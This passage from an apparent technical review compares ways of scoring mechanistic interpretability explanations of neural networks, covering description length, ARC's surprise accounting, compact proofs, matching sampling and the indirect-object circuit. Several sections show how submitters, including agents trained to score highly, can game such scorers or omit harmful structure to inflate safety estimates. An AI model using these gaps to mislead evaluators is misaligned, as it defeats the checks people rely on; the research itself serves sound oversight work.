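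A submitter may also be able to send the weights in fewer than 32 bits each. For example, Bob could recreate the largest-of-four network exactly from a training script and the random seed, if his hardware and software gave the same rounding. The script might take a few thousand bits, far fewer than the weights and fewer than the rule's exceptions, but a reader would learn very little from it about how the finished network works. A charge for length can't rule this out, although a charge for the computation needed to run the script could.

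### How length limits overfitting

Short explanations are also easier to trust on inputs the scorer hasn't tried. Suppose an explanation takes *k* bits and the scorer tests it on *n* independent random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)).

This is an Occam bound, after the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Goldblum and colleagues give it in nearly this form. The derivation takes three steps:

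1. Take one explanation chosen before the tests. By a standard result, the probability that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than ε is at most e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.
2. Give each explanation of *k* bits a share 2<sup>−*k*</sup>δ of the total risk δ. By the Kraft inequality, all the shares together come to no more than δ.
3. Set e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup> equal to 2<sup>−*k*</sup>δ and solve for ε.

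The result covers every possible explanation at once, so it holds even if the submitter saw the test inputs, tried thousands of explanations and handed in the best. The limit on what a scorer can safely reveal works similarly, except that *k* there is the number of bits in the scorer's replies.

With δ = 0.05, the largest possible gap between true and observed error is:

| Length of the explanation | 1,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
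|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 30,000 bits | 3.22 | 0.32 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a gap of 3.22 guarantees nothing. A 30,000-bit explanation would need about 288,000 tests to get the guarantee that a 100-bit one gets from 1,000. Adding tests doesn't reduce the gap for a table, because storing each one adds 30 bits to the table's length, which keeps the gap at about 3.22.

The bound can be very loose. It guarantees nothing for the 32-bit copy on 1,000 tests, although the copy's true error is 0. It can also be useful for very large models, if someone can describe them briefly. Arora and Zhang tried this for ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier whose top five guesses missed the correct label on 4.49 percent of 50,000 test images. Instead of listing the network's weights, they described how to train it, which took 426 bits for a reader who knew about AlexNet, an earlier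 network, and 729 bits for one who didn't. With a slightly sharper bound, they concluded that the true error was at most 7.39 percent using the shorter description and 8.49 percent using the longer one.

This is the same trick as the training script, but it is legitimate here because Arora and Zhang wanted to know whether researchers had overfitted a shared test, not how the classifier works. For the same reason, the bound doesn't require adding bits for references to the network. A code in which "run the network" takes one bit meets all the conditions, and the bound then correctly guarantees that the copy will keep predicting well. The bound protects a scorer against stored answers and lucky fits, but to exclude whole-model accounts, the scorer has to add bits for the weights.

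### Fixing the code in advance

The bound holds only if nobody designed the code with the test in mind. If a submitter could choose the code after seeing the test, they could let the one-bit message "0" stand for their table of 1,000 answers. The table would then have *k* = 1 and an apparent guarantee of about 0.043, even though it fails on nearly every new input.

Arora and Zhang imagine the reader of the code as a Rip van Winkle, an expert who knows everything discovered before the test was created but nothing discovered since. A researcher can write "train with momentum 0.9" because that technique is older than the test. Batch normalization is newer, and it may have become popular partly because it did well on this test, so the researcher has to describe it in full and count the bits of that description toward the total length.

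A scorer of explanations must therefore publish the language and its rules for counting bits before drawing the test inputs. The inputs must also be drawn independently from the range that the explanation claims to cover, because the formula assumes this.

Within these limits, almost any code is allowed. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a poor choice makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. The choice matters more when ranking explanations. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the choice risks becoming arbitrary. For example, the largest-of-four rule is very short in a programming language with a built-in command for the largest of several numbers, but longer in a language where the comparisons have to be written out.

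The invariance theorem puts some limit on how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest program for some data differs by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a version for two-part codes. But the constant can be as long as a program that translates one language into the other, and any such program is much longer than a 51-bit rule. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so a scorer can measure only the explanation it receives. The gap between 51 and 30,000 bits should remain under most reasonable changes of language, but the gap between 238,000 and 266,240 bits is too small to mean much.

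Choosing a code also means choosing which parts of the model an explanation can name. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studied how a small language model attends to the previous token. One attention head did this most strongly, but most heads in the same layer took part. When the researchers split the layer's weight matrices into simpler pieces that could span several heads, the interaction of two pieces accounted for most of the behaviour. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them. A code that names heads would have to list them and describe what each one contributes, whereas a code that names these pieces needs only two names. The second code doesn't necessarily use fewer bits overall, because the dictionary of pieces must also be encoded, but many explanations of the same model can share that dictionary.

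Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities. Using a fixed code makes the explanation's length in bits repeatable, but an explanation that is short in that code may still be complex for a human reader.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, has its own version of the two-part charge. ARC works with heuristic explanations, which give a best guess on the assumption that a system has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved how often the digit 0 appears in π, but if we treat the digits as random, the best guess is one time in ten. Unlike a proof, the guess can change when somebody notices more structure.

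ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores such an explanation by asking how surprising the behaviour is once we have it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts how many things had to "work out" for no apparent reason, or how many free parameters the explanation has. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given the explanation.

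The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves both read all eight inputs. Each half combines them in pairs through seven AND or OR gates until one value is left, and a final gate combines the two halves' values. NOT gates flip some of the values. The gates look random, but the circuit always outputs TRUE.

With **no explanation**, the total is 256 bits. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible inputs, and each TRUE adds one bit if TRUE and FALSE are equally likely.

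**The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. It costs one bit to point out that the gate is an OR and not an AND. Each output now costs log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75) bits, and the total is

1 + 256 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, and the two inputs of the final gate are partners too, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one partner has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits.

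The pattern means that the two halves tend to disagree. At the first layer, partners are always opposite, a correlation of −1. If the next pair of gates consists of an AND and an OR, the values stay opposite, but if both gates are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Nobody has pointed out a pattern in the gate types yet, so the explanation treats each case as equally likely and the correlation halves at every layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final OR gate is therefore slightly less likely to receive two FALSE values, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is

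16 + 256 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

**The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. This costs one bit for each of the seven pairs. The bottom half now always gives the opposite of the top half, by the rule that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR must output TRUE. Nothing remains to be explained, and the total is

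23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The third explanation added 15 bits and saved barely more than that, so it improved on the second by less than a tenth of a bit. The final explanation depends on it, but an automated search that kept only changes with a clear benefit would have discarded it.

ARC also explains why 23 bits is probably the best possible total. The circuit's designer chose the gates of the top half at random, copied them with everything negated, and joined the two halves with an OR, so there is no further structure to find unless some arose by chance. More generally, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. By the same standard, if a network has memorised facts and no explanation does better than a table of them, ARC would accept the table.

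### Explaining a circuit instead of replacing it

Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who described surprise accounting, agrees that it shares its basic idea with minimum description length, but says that the two solve different problems. Minimum description length chooses a model for some data. Here the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, and the best model would be a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE, or "*x* or not *x*" if the circuit had to contain gates. Either one is much shorter than 23 bits of observations about gates, but neither explains why the original circuit always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the original circuit is given and the goal is to explain its output.

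The same distinction applies to the largest-of-four network. "It outputs the largest token" compresses the network's answers very well, but so does the knockout tournament, and a two-part code that covers only outputs will favour whichever is shorter to write. The tournament's errors add to its code length only if the behaviour being encoded includes the results of interventions. Under surprise accounting, the explanation would instead have to identify features of the 8,320 weights that make the correct answer likely, and the weights contain no early rounds that the tournament explanation could cite.

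Under surprise accounting, the explainer also needs access to the network, and this access created the loophole in the two-part code. Surprise accounting closes the loophole by counting, in bits, what the explainer finds in the network. Someone could run the Boolean circuit on every input and report that it always outputs TRUE, but this only restates the 256 outcomes and still counts as 256 bits.

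Nobody can check every input of a large network, so the behaviour to explain would have to come from a sample. Hilton suggests starting with a statement such as "the model does this harmful thing less than once in a million tries", finding the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and using it to work out how likely the harmful behaviour is. In the Boolean circuit, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one if we knew only that at least 99 percent of outputs were TRUE, and it would imply that the rest are TRUE as well. ARC would like to automate the search by giving an explanation free parameters and adjusting them by gradient descent to lower the total surprise.

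For now, the number of bits to charge is partly a matter of judgement. The OR gate counts as one bit because the example assumes that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. It would count as more if other kinds of gate were possible. One could also argue that the explanation should count about four bits for specifying which of the 15 gates it means. Hilton calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and sees it as an obstacle to making the method precise. ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several such assumptions, or that use subjective ones without exact probabilities. There is no agreed equivalent of the example's equal-likelihood assumption for a real network.

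An explanation can also mislead by being one-sided. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the example of an argument that computes all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones. A program that relies on this argument may greatly overestimate the sum. The paper suggests using surprise accounting to search for better arguments, because it charges for each computation and so favours short arguments over exhaustive ones. But according to the paper, the charge probably won't stop a selective argument from misleading the program. The paper also tries several formal rules for combining selective arguments and finds none of them adequate.

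## What does charging for computation add to charging for length?

Charging for length can fail to penalize a whole-model account, because a short training script can recreate all of a network's weights. But the script doesn't reduce the computation needed to find out how the network behaves, and a scorer can charge for that computation too.

### Which length matters

Researchers disagree about whether length deserves this much attention and about which length to measure. One interpretability researcher argued that it is premature to worry about balancing an explanation's length against its fidelity. The researcher compared their own failure to understand how GPT-4 can talk to a seventeenth-century scholar's failure to understand how a car can move. The scholar would need the basic idea of a combustion engine, not a description of every plate and cable. For a language model, the equivalent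 would be a sketch of a talking program that a person could write by hand.

Others doubted that such a sketch exists, because a language model may be a vast collection of rules of thumb. In that case, only a very complex explanation of it would be illuminating.

A researcher from the Compact Proofs project, which produced the largest-of-four network, replied that the length to measure is that of the full record of running the network on every input in its training data, not that of the weights, which correspond to the car's blueprint. Someone who already knew that sparks ignite petrol could in principle follow a car's motion frame by frame and be convinced that it moves, lacking only a version short enough to hold in their head. On this view, understanding a network means shortening that record.

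This doesn't fully answer the first researcher, because a shorter record might not contain anything like the idea of an engine. But it gives a scorer something definite to count.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues count it by turning an explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy:

1. Choose a statement to prove, of the form "over all inputs, this network's accuracy is at least *b*".
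2. Write a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number. The explanation determines which cases the program checks and which it can skip.
3. Prove mathematically that the program's number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
4. Run the program on the actual weights. The number it returns is *b*, and the record of the run completes the proof.

The mathematical argument in step 3 is short compared with the weights, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the length of the record in step 4. They approximate that length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs.

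At one extreme, a proof can establish only that the network's accuracy is at least zero, which takes no computation and is useless. At the other, running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy. A useful explanation should make possible a proof that takes far less computation than running every input and gives a much better bound than zero.

The program also has to handle whatever the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts values from random inputs, but a proof has to give them whichever values do the most harm. The researchers call this a pessimal ablation.

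This change removes some of the ways false explanations passed causal scrubbing. Worst-case replacements never correct an answer, whereas random ones could correct as many as they spoiled. Step 3 also holds for every possible set of weights, so a false explanation can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true value. For example, a program built on the claim "it finds the largest token" would return a number close to zero when run on a network that outputs the smallest.

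### What the proofs cost

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. One is the brute-force proof, which checks every input, one is the cubic proof, and the other 100 are variants of an even shorter proof.

The cubic proof uses the way the attention head combines tokens. In the input 3, 17, 41, 40, for example, 41 is the largest token, and 40 has a special role because the network gives its answer at the last position. The other two tokens can only draw attention away from 41. Because the head outputs a weighted average, a mixture of 3 and 17 can't, roughly speaking, do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. The program therefore checks simpler inputs such as 3, 3, 41, 40 and 17, 17, 41, 40. If the network gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too.

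These simple inputs contain at most three different tokens, and token order hardly matters, so the program assumes the worst order for each combination. That leaves about 180,000 combinations to check instead of 16.8 million inputs. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which gives the proof its name.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three tokens. Tokens far below the largest receive very little attention, so the program can treat them as a group and assume the most harmful one is present. It also separates effects that depend on different tokens. For example, the last token has a small direct effect on the output scores that bypasses the attention head. The program finds the worst direct effect of any last token and applies it to every case, instead of pairing every last token with every largest token.

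This saves work, but it can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 points to the right answer when the largest token is even and nothing when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 5, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers' "mean+diff trick" avoids much of this loss. For each value of the shared token (here, the largest token), the program moves the average of the second part into the first before looking for the worst cases, which gives 5 in this example. The trick helps only if the second part depends mostly on the shared token, which the program's author has to know from studying the network.

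| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy, average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup> | 0.9992 | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | 0.9531 | 2<sup>14</sup> |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.702 | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.349 | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 2<sup>22</sup> | 0.675 | 2<sup>12</sup> |

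(The researchers rounded the operations and dimensions to the nearest power of 2.)

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the share of inputs it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes sixteen times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but it certifies only 70 percent of inputs, even though the networks get nearly all of the other 30 percent right.

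The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure are all correct. The brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 2<sup>24</sup> inputs, or 2<sup>30</sup> numbers.

Across the strategies, proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained tend to be shorter, but the last row is an exception. There, the program replaces the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, "larger tokens get more attention". This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The replacement halves the unexplained dimensions, yet the proof takes slightly more operations than the ordinary sub-cubic one.

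The 151 networks also provide a test of mechanistic faithfulness. The same simplification is more faithful to some networks than to others, because the strongest attention pattern dominates to different degrees. At a fixed proof length, certified accuracy tended to be higher when the simplification was more faithful. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in faithfulness accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in certified accuracy. Comparing outputs would have shown almost no difference between these networks, since nearly all of them are more than 99 percent accurate.

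### What copies and tables cost

A whole-model account doesn't let the program skip any computation. Whether the submitter sends all 8,320 weights, a training script, or the instruction "run it", the program must still run the network on every input, which takes 2<sup>47</sup> operations.

Checking the complete lookup table takes at least as much computation, because verifying its entries means running the network on every input. A table of 1,000 inputs takes much less computation to check, but it certifies only those inputs. Its bound is therefore at most 1,000 ÷ 16,777,216, or about 0.006 percent, even if it matches the network on all of them. A fitted imitation saves computation only if the submitter can prove that it agrees with the network without comparing the two on every input.

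Counting operations reveals a copy of the network, which the count of unexplained dimensions would not catch by itself. Read literally, the count of dimensions would let a submitter assume only the network's known architecture and describe its behaviour completely with 8,320 free parameters. That is about 2<sup>13</sup>, the same rounded figure as for the sub-cubic proof.

Charging for computation also makes the scorer's choice of language matter less. Suppose an explanation lists which pairs of 256 activations are correlated, at one bit per pair. Listing every pair takes 32,640 bits. If the language has a built-in command for "use every pair", the same explanation takes only a few bits, but running it still requires the arithmetic for all 32,640 pairs.

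Counting operations is an imperfect measure too. Some of the 102 strategies use fewer operations partly because of careful programming, such as storing intermediate results for reuse, which takes skill but little insight into the network. The method has so far mostly confirmed what its inventors had already worked out, and they say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, where the program still multiplies out the full matrices.

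### Small errors under worst-case treatment

The simplified attention in the table is computed from the full matrix of attention scores, which is the product of four matrices. Simplifying each of the four before multiplying them would take less computation. Gross and colleagues tried this, and both the individual errors and the combined error were small. But the proof had to allow for the worst way the four errors might combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became trivial.

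A toy calculation shows how quickly worst-case error can outgrow typical error. Suppose a layer adds up 100 errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total is typically about 10, but at worst it is 100. If the next layer adds up 100 such totals with random signs, the result is typically about 100 and at worst 10,000. The worst case is therefore about 10 times the typical one after one layer and 100 times after two, and would be ten billion times after ten.

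A proof can avoid this only by showing why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason a person could understand, because the errors have no structure.

In a scorer, this penalizes honest explanations as well as degenerate ones. Someone who understood a deep network's main algorithm perfectly, but not its noise, might be unable to prove anything about its accuracy. Brute force would still give the exact answer, but it would take an infeasible amount of computation for a large model.

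### How far proofs have come since 2024

Gross and colleagues tested their approach on another 604 networks of the same simple type, with inputs of different lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* presents the method as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source and cites two later papers that use it. It gives no example of a bound for a full-sized language model.

Other researchers have made narrower claims that a computer can check. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts mechanisms from a transformer one block at a time and attaches a certificate to each. It then combines these into a certificate for the whole model, which summarises how the model performs when the extracted blocks are run together. Such a certificate is easier to obtain than a lower bound that holds for every possible input.

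*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers, programs that either prove a logical statement or return a counterexample. For a small circuit, a solver can check whether it makes the same decision as a simple reference program on every input in a stated range. It can also check whether each connection in the circuit is necessary and whether small changes to the internal values could alter the decision. The researchers say they aren't trying to verify arbitrary language models. After failing to find suitable circuits in trained models, they turned to building models that a solver could handle.

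A solver checks the whole range of inputs at once, so the tests don't need to be hidden. But comparing decisions still can't distinguish the knockout tournament from "attend to the largest token and copy it".

### Estimates that assume no structure

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but thinks provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. In its view, proof is too strict a standard because it must account for every way a network's parts could interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour.

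In ARC's example, a neuron in an early layer of an image classifier detects curves, and its connections to a later neuron suggest that the later one does too. A proof would also have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the early one's signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one. The heuristic explanations that ARC scores by surprise accounting rely on the same assumption.

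In the toy calculation, a heuristic explanation would assume that the errors have unrelated signs and estimate their total at about 10 after one layer. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote such an explanation for the largest-of-four network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

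Unlike a proven bound, which can't exceed the true accuracy even if the submitter is dishonest, an estimate can be too high if the network has some harmful structure that nobody has mentioned. A submitter who wants a high estimate has a reason not to mention it.

### Matching random sampling

Once estimates are allowed, random sampling is an alternative to explanation that takes little computation. Someone who knows nothing about the largest-of-four network can run it on 1,000 random inputs and report the share it gets right. The result will typically be within about 0.001 of the true accuracy, while the cubic proof's bound is off by 0.046. Even a single random run, which can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, has a root-mean-square error of about 0.028, which is smaller than the cubic bound's error.

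ARC's *Competing with sampling* makes this competitor the standard. Its "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture about programs that estimate a network's average output with the help of an explanation. For any network there should be an explanation, not much longer than the network's own weights, that lets such a program meet three requirements for every number of runs *N*:

- It takes no more computation than running the network on *N* random inputs, up to a constant factor.
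- Its average squared error is no larger than that of *N* random runs, which is the variance of the network's output divided by *N*.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

For the largest-of-four network and *N* = 1,000, the program would have to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.0009.

The third requirement is important because random sampling meets the first two by definition. A submitter could offer the instruction "run it 1,000 times" as an explanation, and the charge for computation would not exclude this whole-model account. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the program then finds an output of 1 on each of the 100 inputs it tries, out of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible ones. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic program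 has to return 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it has no structural reason to treat the untested inputs like the tested ones, so a stored answer counts only for its own input.

ARC also explains how a mechanistic program could do as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, and a naive argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The difference might arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation can include. Or it might arise because only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation should mention only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The 49 percent is due to chance, so the program finds it by checking the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and guesses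 50 percent for the rest.

The largest gains should come from rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, so sampling would take around 10<sup>18</sup> runs to produce it once. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total.

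*Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, tied to practical value. The definition would be unusual because ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as a program can use them. A scorer built on this standard would reward explanations that save computation, and readers might learn nothing from some of them.

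### An explanation that states the answer

ARC found that its first version of the principle allowed a degenerate explanation. The explanation could just be the average output, which the program could read out. For the largest-of-four network, it would be the number 0.9992.

ARC's remedy splits the input into two parts, a context and the rest. The explanation is fixed before the context is drawn at random. The program then has to estimate the network's average output for that context, and its error is averaged over all contexts.

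This works only if there are too many contexts to store. If the context were the first two tokens of the largest-of-four network's input, a table would need 4,096 averages, fewer than the network's 8,320 weights, and it would pass. With the first three tokens as the context, the table would need 262,144 averages, more than thirty for each weight. The remedy thus combines a hidden test with a limit on length.

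ARC doesn't require the program to check that an explanation is true. In the version it hopes to use, an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time that training takes, so ARC can trust the explanation's source. A scorer can't trust the source of explanations that come from strangers or from agents trained to score highly. ARC says that requiring verification would multiply the time the program must be allowed by the size of the network's parameters, and doubts that this would be practical.

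### Results on random networks

In 2025, ARC reported that it could match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies a list of random linear inequalities. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave the first full result for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, they estimated the average output over random inputs without running the network.

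Their method keeps track of cumulants, which are statistics that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and are zero if it doesn't. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Here the averages are 0, the variances are 1, and all the others are 0.
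2. At each multiplication by weights, work out the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each non-linear function, approximate the new cumulants with the first few terms of a series.
4. At the output, read off the average.

Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate, but in the basic version each extra order takes about *n* times as much work, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. A more compact way of storing the higher-order cumulants saves a factor of *n*. With it, the method provably matches the error of sampling while using about *n* times less computation. The proof applies only to networks of fixed depth with polynomial non-linear functions, and only when the target error is small enough.

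ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests on ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions of the method beat sampling at computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the operations. They did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as *N* random runs, their relative error was sometimes under 30 percent for events with a probability of 1 in 100*N*, which *N* random runs would usually miss.

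Scoring by running time instead of operations could, however, reverse the ranking of the method and sampling. The method often took longer than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimise it.

The result also reveals little so far about explanations. A random network has learned nothing, so there is nothing to explain, and the method uses no explanation beyond the weights. The method works because the higher-order cumulants of a wide random network are small. In a trained network, some higher-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the program would need an explanation to identify them. ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but trained networks in general remain an open problem.

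People disagree about whether ARC can solve it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi argued that explaining anything interesting depended on a sub-problem that seemed extremely hard and that nobody knew how to solve. A later reply from ARC's side says the plan is now more concrete and no longer seems to require solving that sub-problem. ARC now imagines a family of programs, one for each computational budget. A highly structured quantity needs an explanation of its structure, but a random one needs no explanation at any budget.

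One of ARC's ideas for trained networks brings back the charge for length. The explanation would describe a structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, which amounts to compressing them. The program could then treat whatever the description leaves out as random. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The structure worth describing would then be in the scrambled result, and a short description of the weights might not reveal it.

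## Should complexity be a fixed budget, a penalty or a curve?

A scorer that can measure an explanation's length, weights or computation still has to weigh that size against fidelity. For the largest-of-four network, the copy wins on fidelity and the rule wins on size, so the overall winner depends on how the scorer combines the two numbers. There are three common ways to do it:

- **A budget** sets a ceiling *B* and picks the account with the lowest error among those with size ≤ *B*.
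- **A penalty** picks the account with the lowest value of error + λ × size, where λ is the price of one unit of size.
- **A curve** reports, for every size *s*, best(*s*) = the lowest error among accounts with size ≤ *s*. It doesn't pick a winner.

The trade-off that Gross and colleagues found between the length of a proof and the accuracy it certifies is a curve of this kind.

### An account that no penalty selects

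Suppose a scorer receives three accounts of the same behaviour:

| Account | Size | Error | Total with λ = 0.002 | Total with λ = 0.007 | Total with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Large | 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.02 |

Neither of the other accounts beats the middle one on both error and size, since the small one makes more errors and the large one is bigger. Yet no value of λ selects the middle account, because λ would have to be below about 0.0033 for it to beat the small one (0.20 + 40λ < 0.30 + 10λ) and above 0.018 for it to beat the large one (0.20 + 40λ < 0.02 + 50λ). A budget of 45 does select it, because that excludes the large account.

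With a penalty, a slight increase in λ can also replace an account of size 50 with one of size 10, because the larger account scores better when λ is below 0.007 and the smaller one scores better when it is above.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether the limit is on total reading or on the size of each account. Using the large account three-quarters of the time and the small one otherwise gives an average size of 40 and an average error of 0.09, less than half the middle account's error. A team that has to explain a hundred behaviours and cares about the total amount of reading can use this mixture, so the penalty correctly rules out the middle account. But a person who can hold only 45 units in mind at once needs a budget, because the large account exceeds that limit.

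A penalty also needs a value for λ. The two-part code avoids choosing one by measuring both terms in bits, so that one bit of explanation counts as much as one bit of error. *Evaluating Explanations* uses nearly the same sum, log accuracy minus complexity, and calls an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit would improve the total. But the weight of size relative to the error rate still depends on the number of tests. The error term grows with that number, so doubling the tests halves the relative weight of size.

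### What a submitter gains from each rule

A fixed budget doesn't penalize complexity below the limit, so submitters have a reason to use all of it. Suppose a scorer allows 10,000 bits for the largest-of-four network. The rule takes about 51 bits. A submitter can use the rest to list 331 of the network's 13,422 mistakes, at 30 bits each, and beat the plain rule by about 0.00002. A reader learns nothing general from the list. If the limit is high enough to fit a copy of the network, a submitter can win by submitting the copy.

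Under a penalty of λ per bit, a submitter gains by adding anything that reduces error by more than λ for each bit added. If the test is a known set of 1,000 inputs, storing the answer to one that the explanation gets wrong lowers the error by 0.001 and adds 30 bits, so it improves the score whenever λ is below 1/30,000. If error is measured over all 16.8 million inputs, the same entry improves the score only when λ is below about two billionths. A λ high enough to deter lookup tables on a large test may therefore be too low to deter them on a small one.

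A full curve is harder to exploit because padding helps only at the sizes where it fits. But two curves can cross, and then neither account is better at every size. Most benchmarks rank such accounts by reducing each curve to one number, usually an area, so submitters can concentrate on the sizes that contribute most to that number.

### The original indirect-object circuit

Research on circuits has used all three rules, and one of its best-known studies also used a set of pass-or-fail tests. That study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), explained how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

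They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* is left intact, and *F*(*M*) the same for the whole model. They set three criteria:

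- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87 percent.
- **Completeness:** for every set *K* of heads in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. The circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* for which |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is large. Each head should matter at least when certain others are missing.

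The completeness test is needed because a model can contain backup components. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because eight backup heads took over. An account that omits the backups can match the model's outputs but will be wrong about what happens when the name movers are removed. The set *K* in the minimality test has the same purpose, since a backup head looks useless until the heads it replaces are gone.

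A whole-model account passes the first two tests, so only minimality can exclude it. Minimality is a weak test here because the researchers chose a suitable *K* for each head, and the least important heads changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

Completeness was harder to meet. There are about 67 million possible sets *K*, so the researchers tested only some of them. They found no large gap with random sets or whole groups of heads, but a search that built up *K* one head at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

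They also tried a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Because it is smaller and matches better, it would beat the full circuit under a budget, a penalty or a curve. Only the completeness test showed what it was missing, and even then, the search for the worst *K* found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

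### From one circuit to a curve

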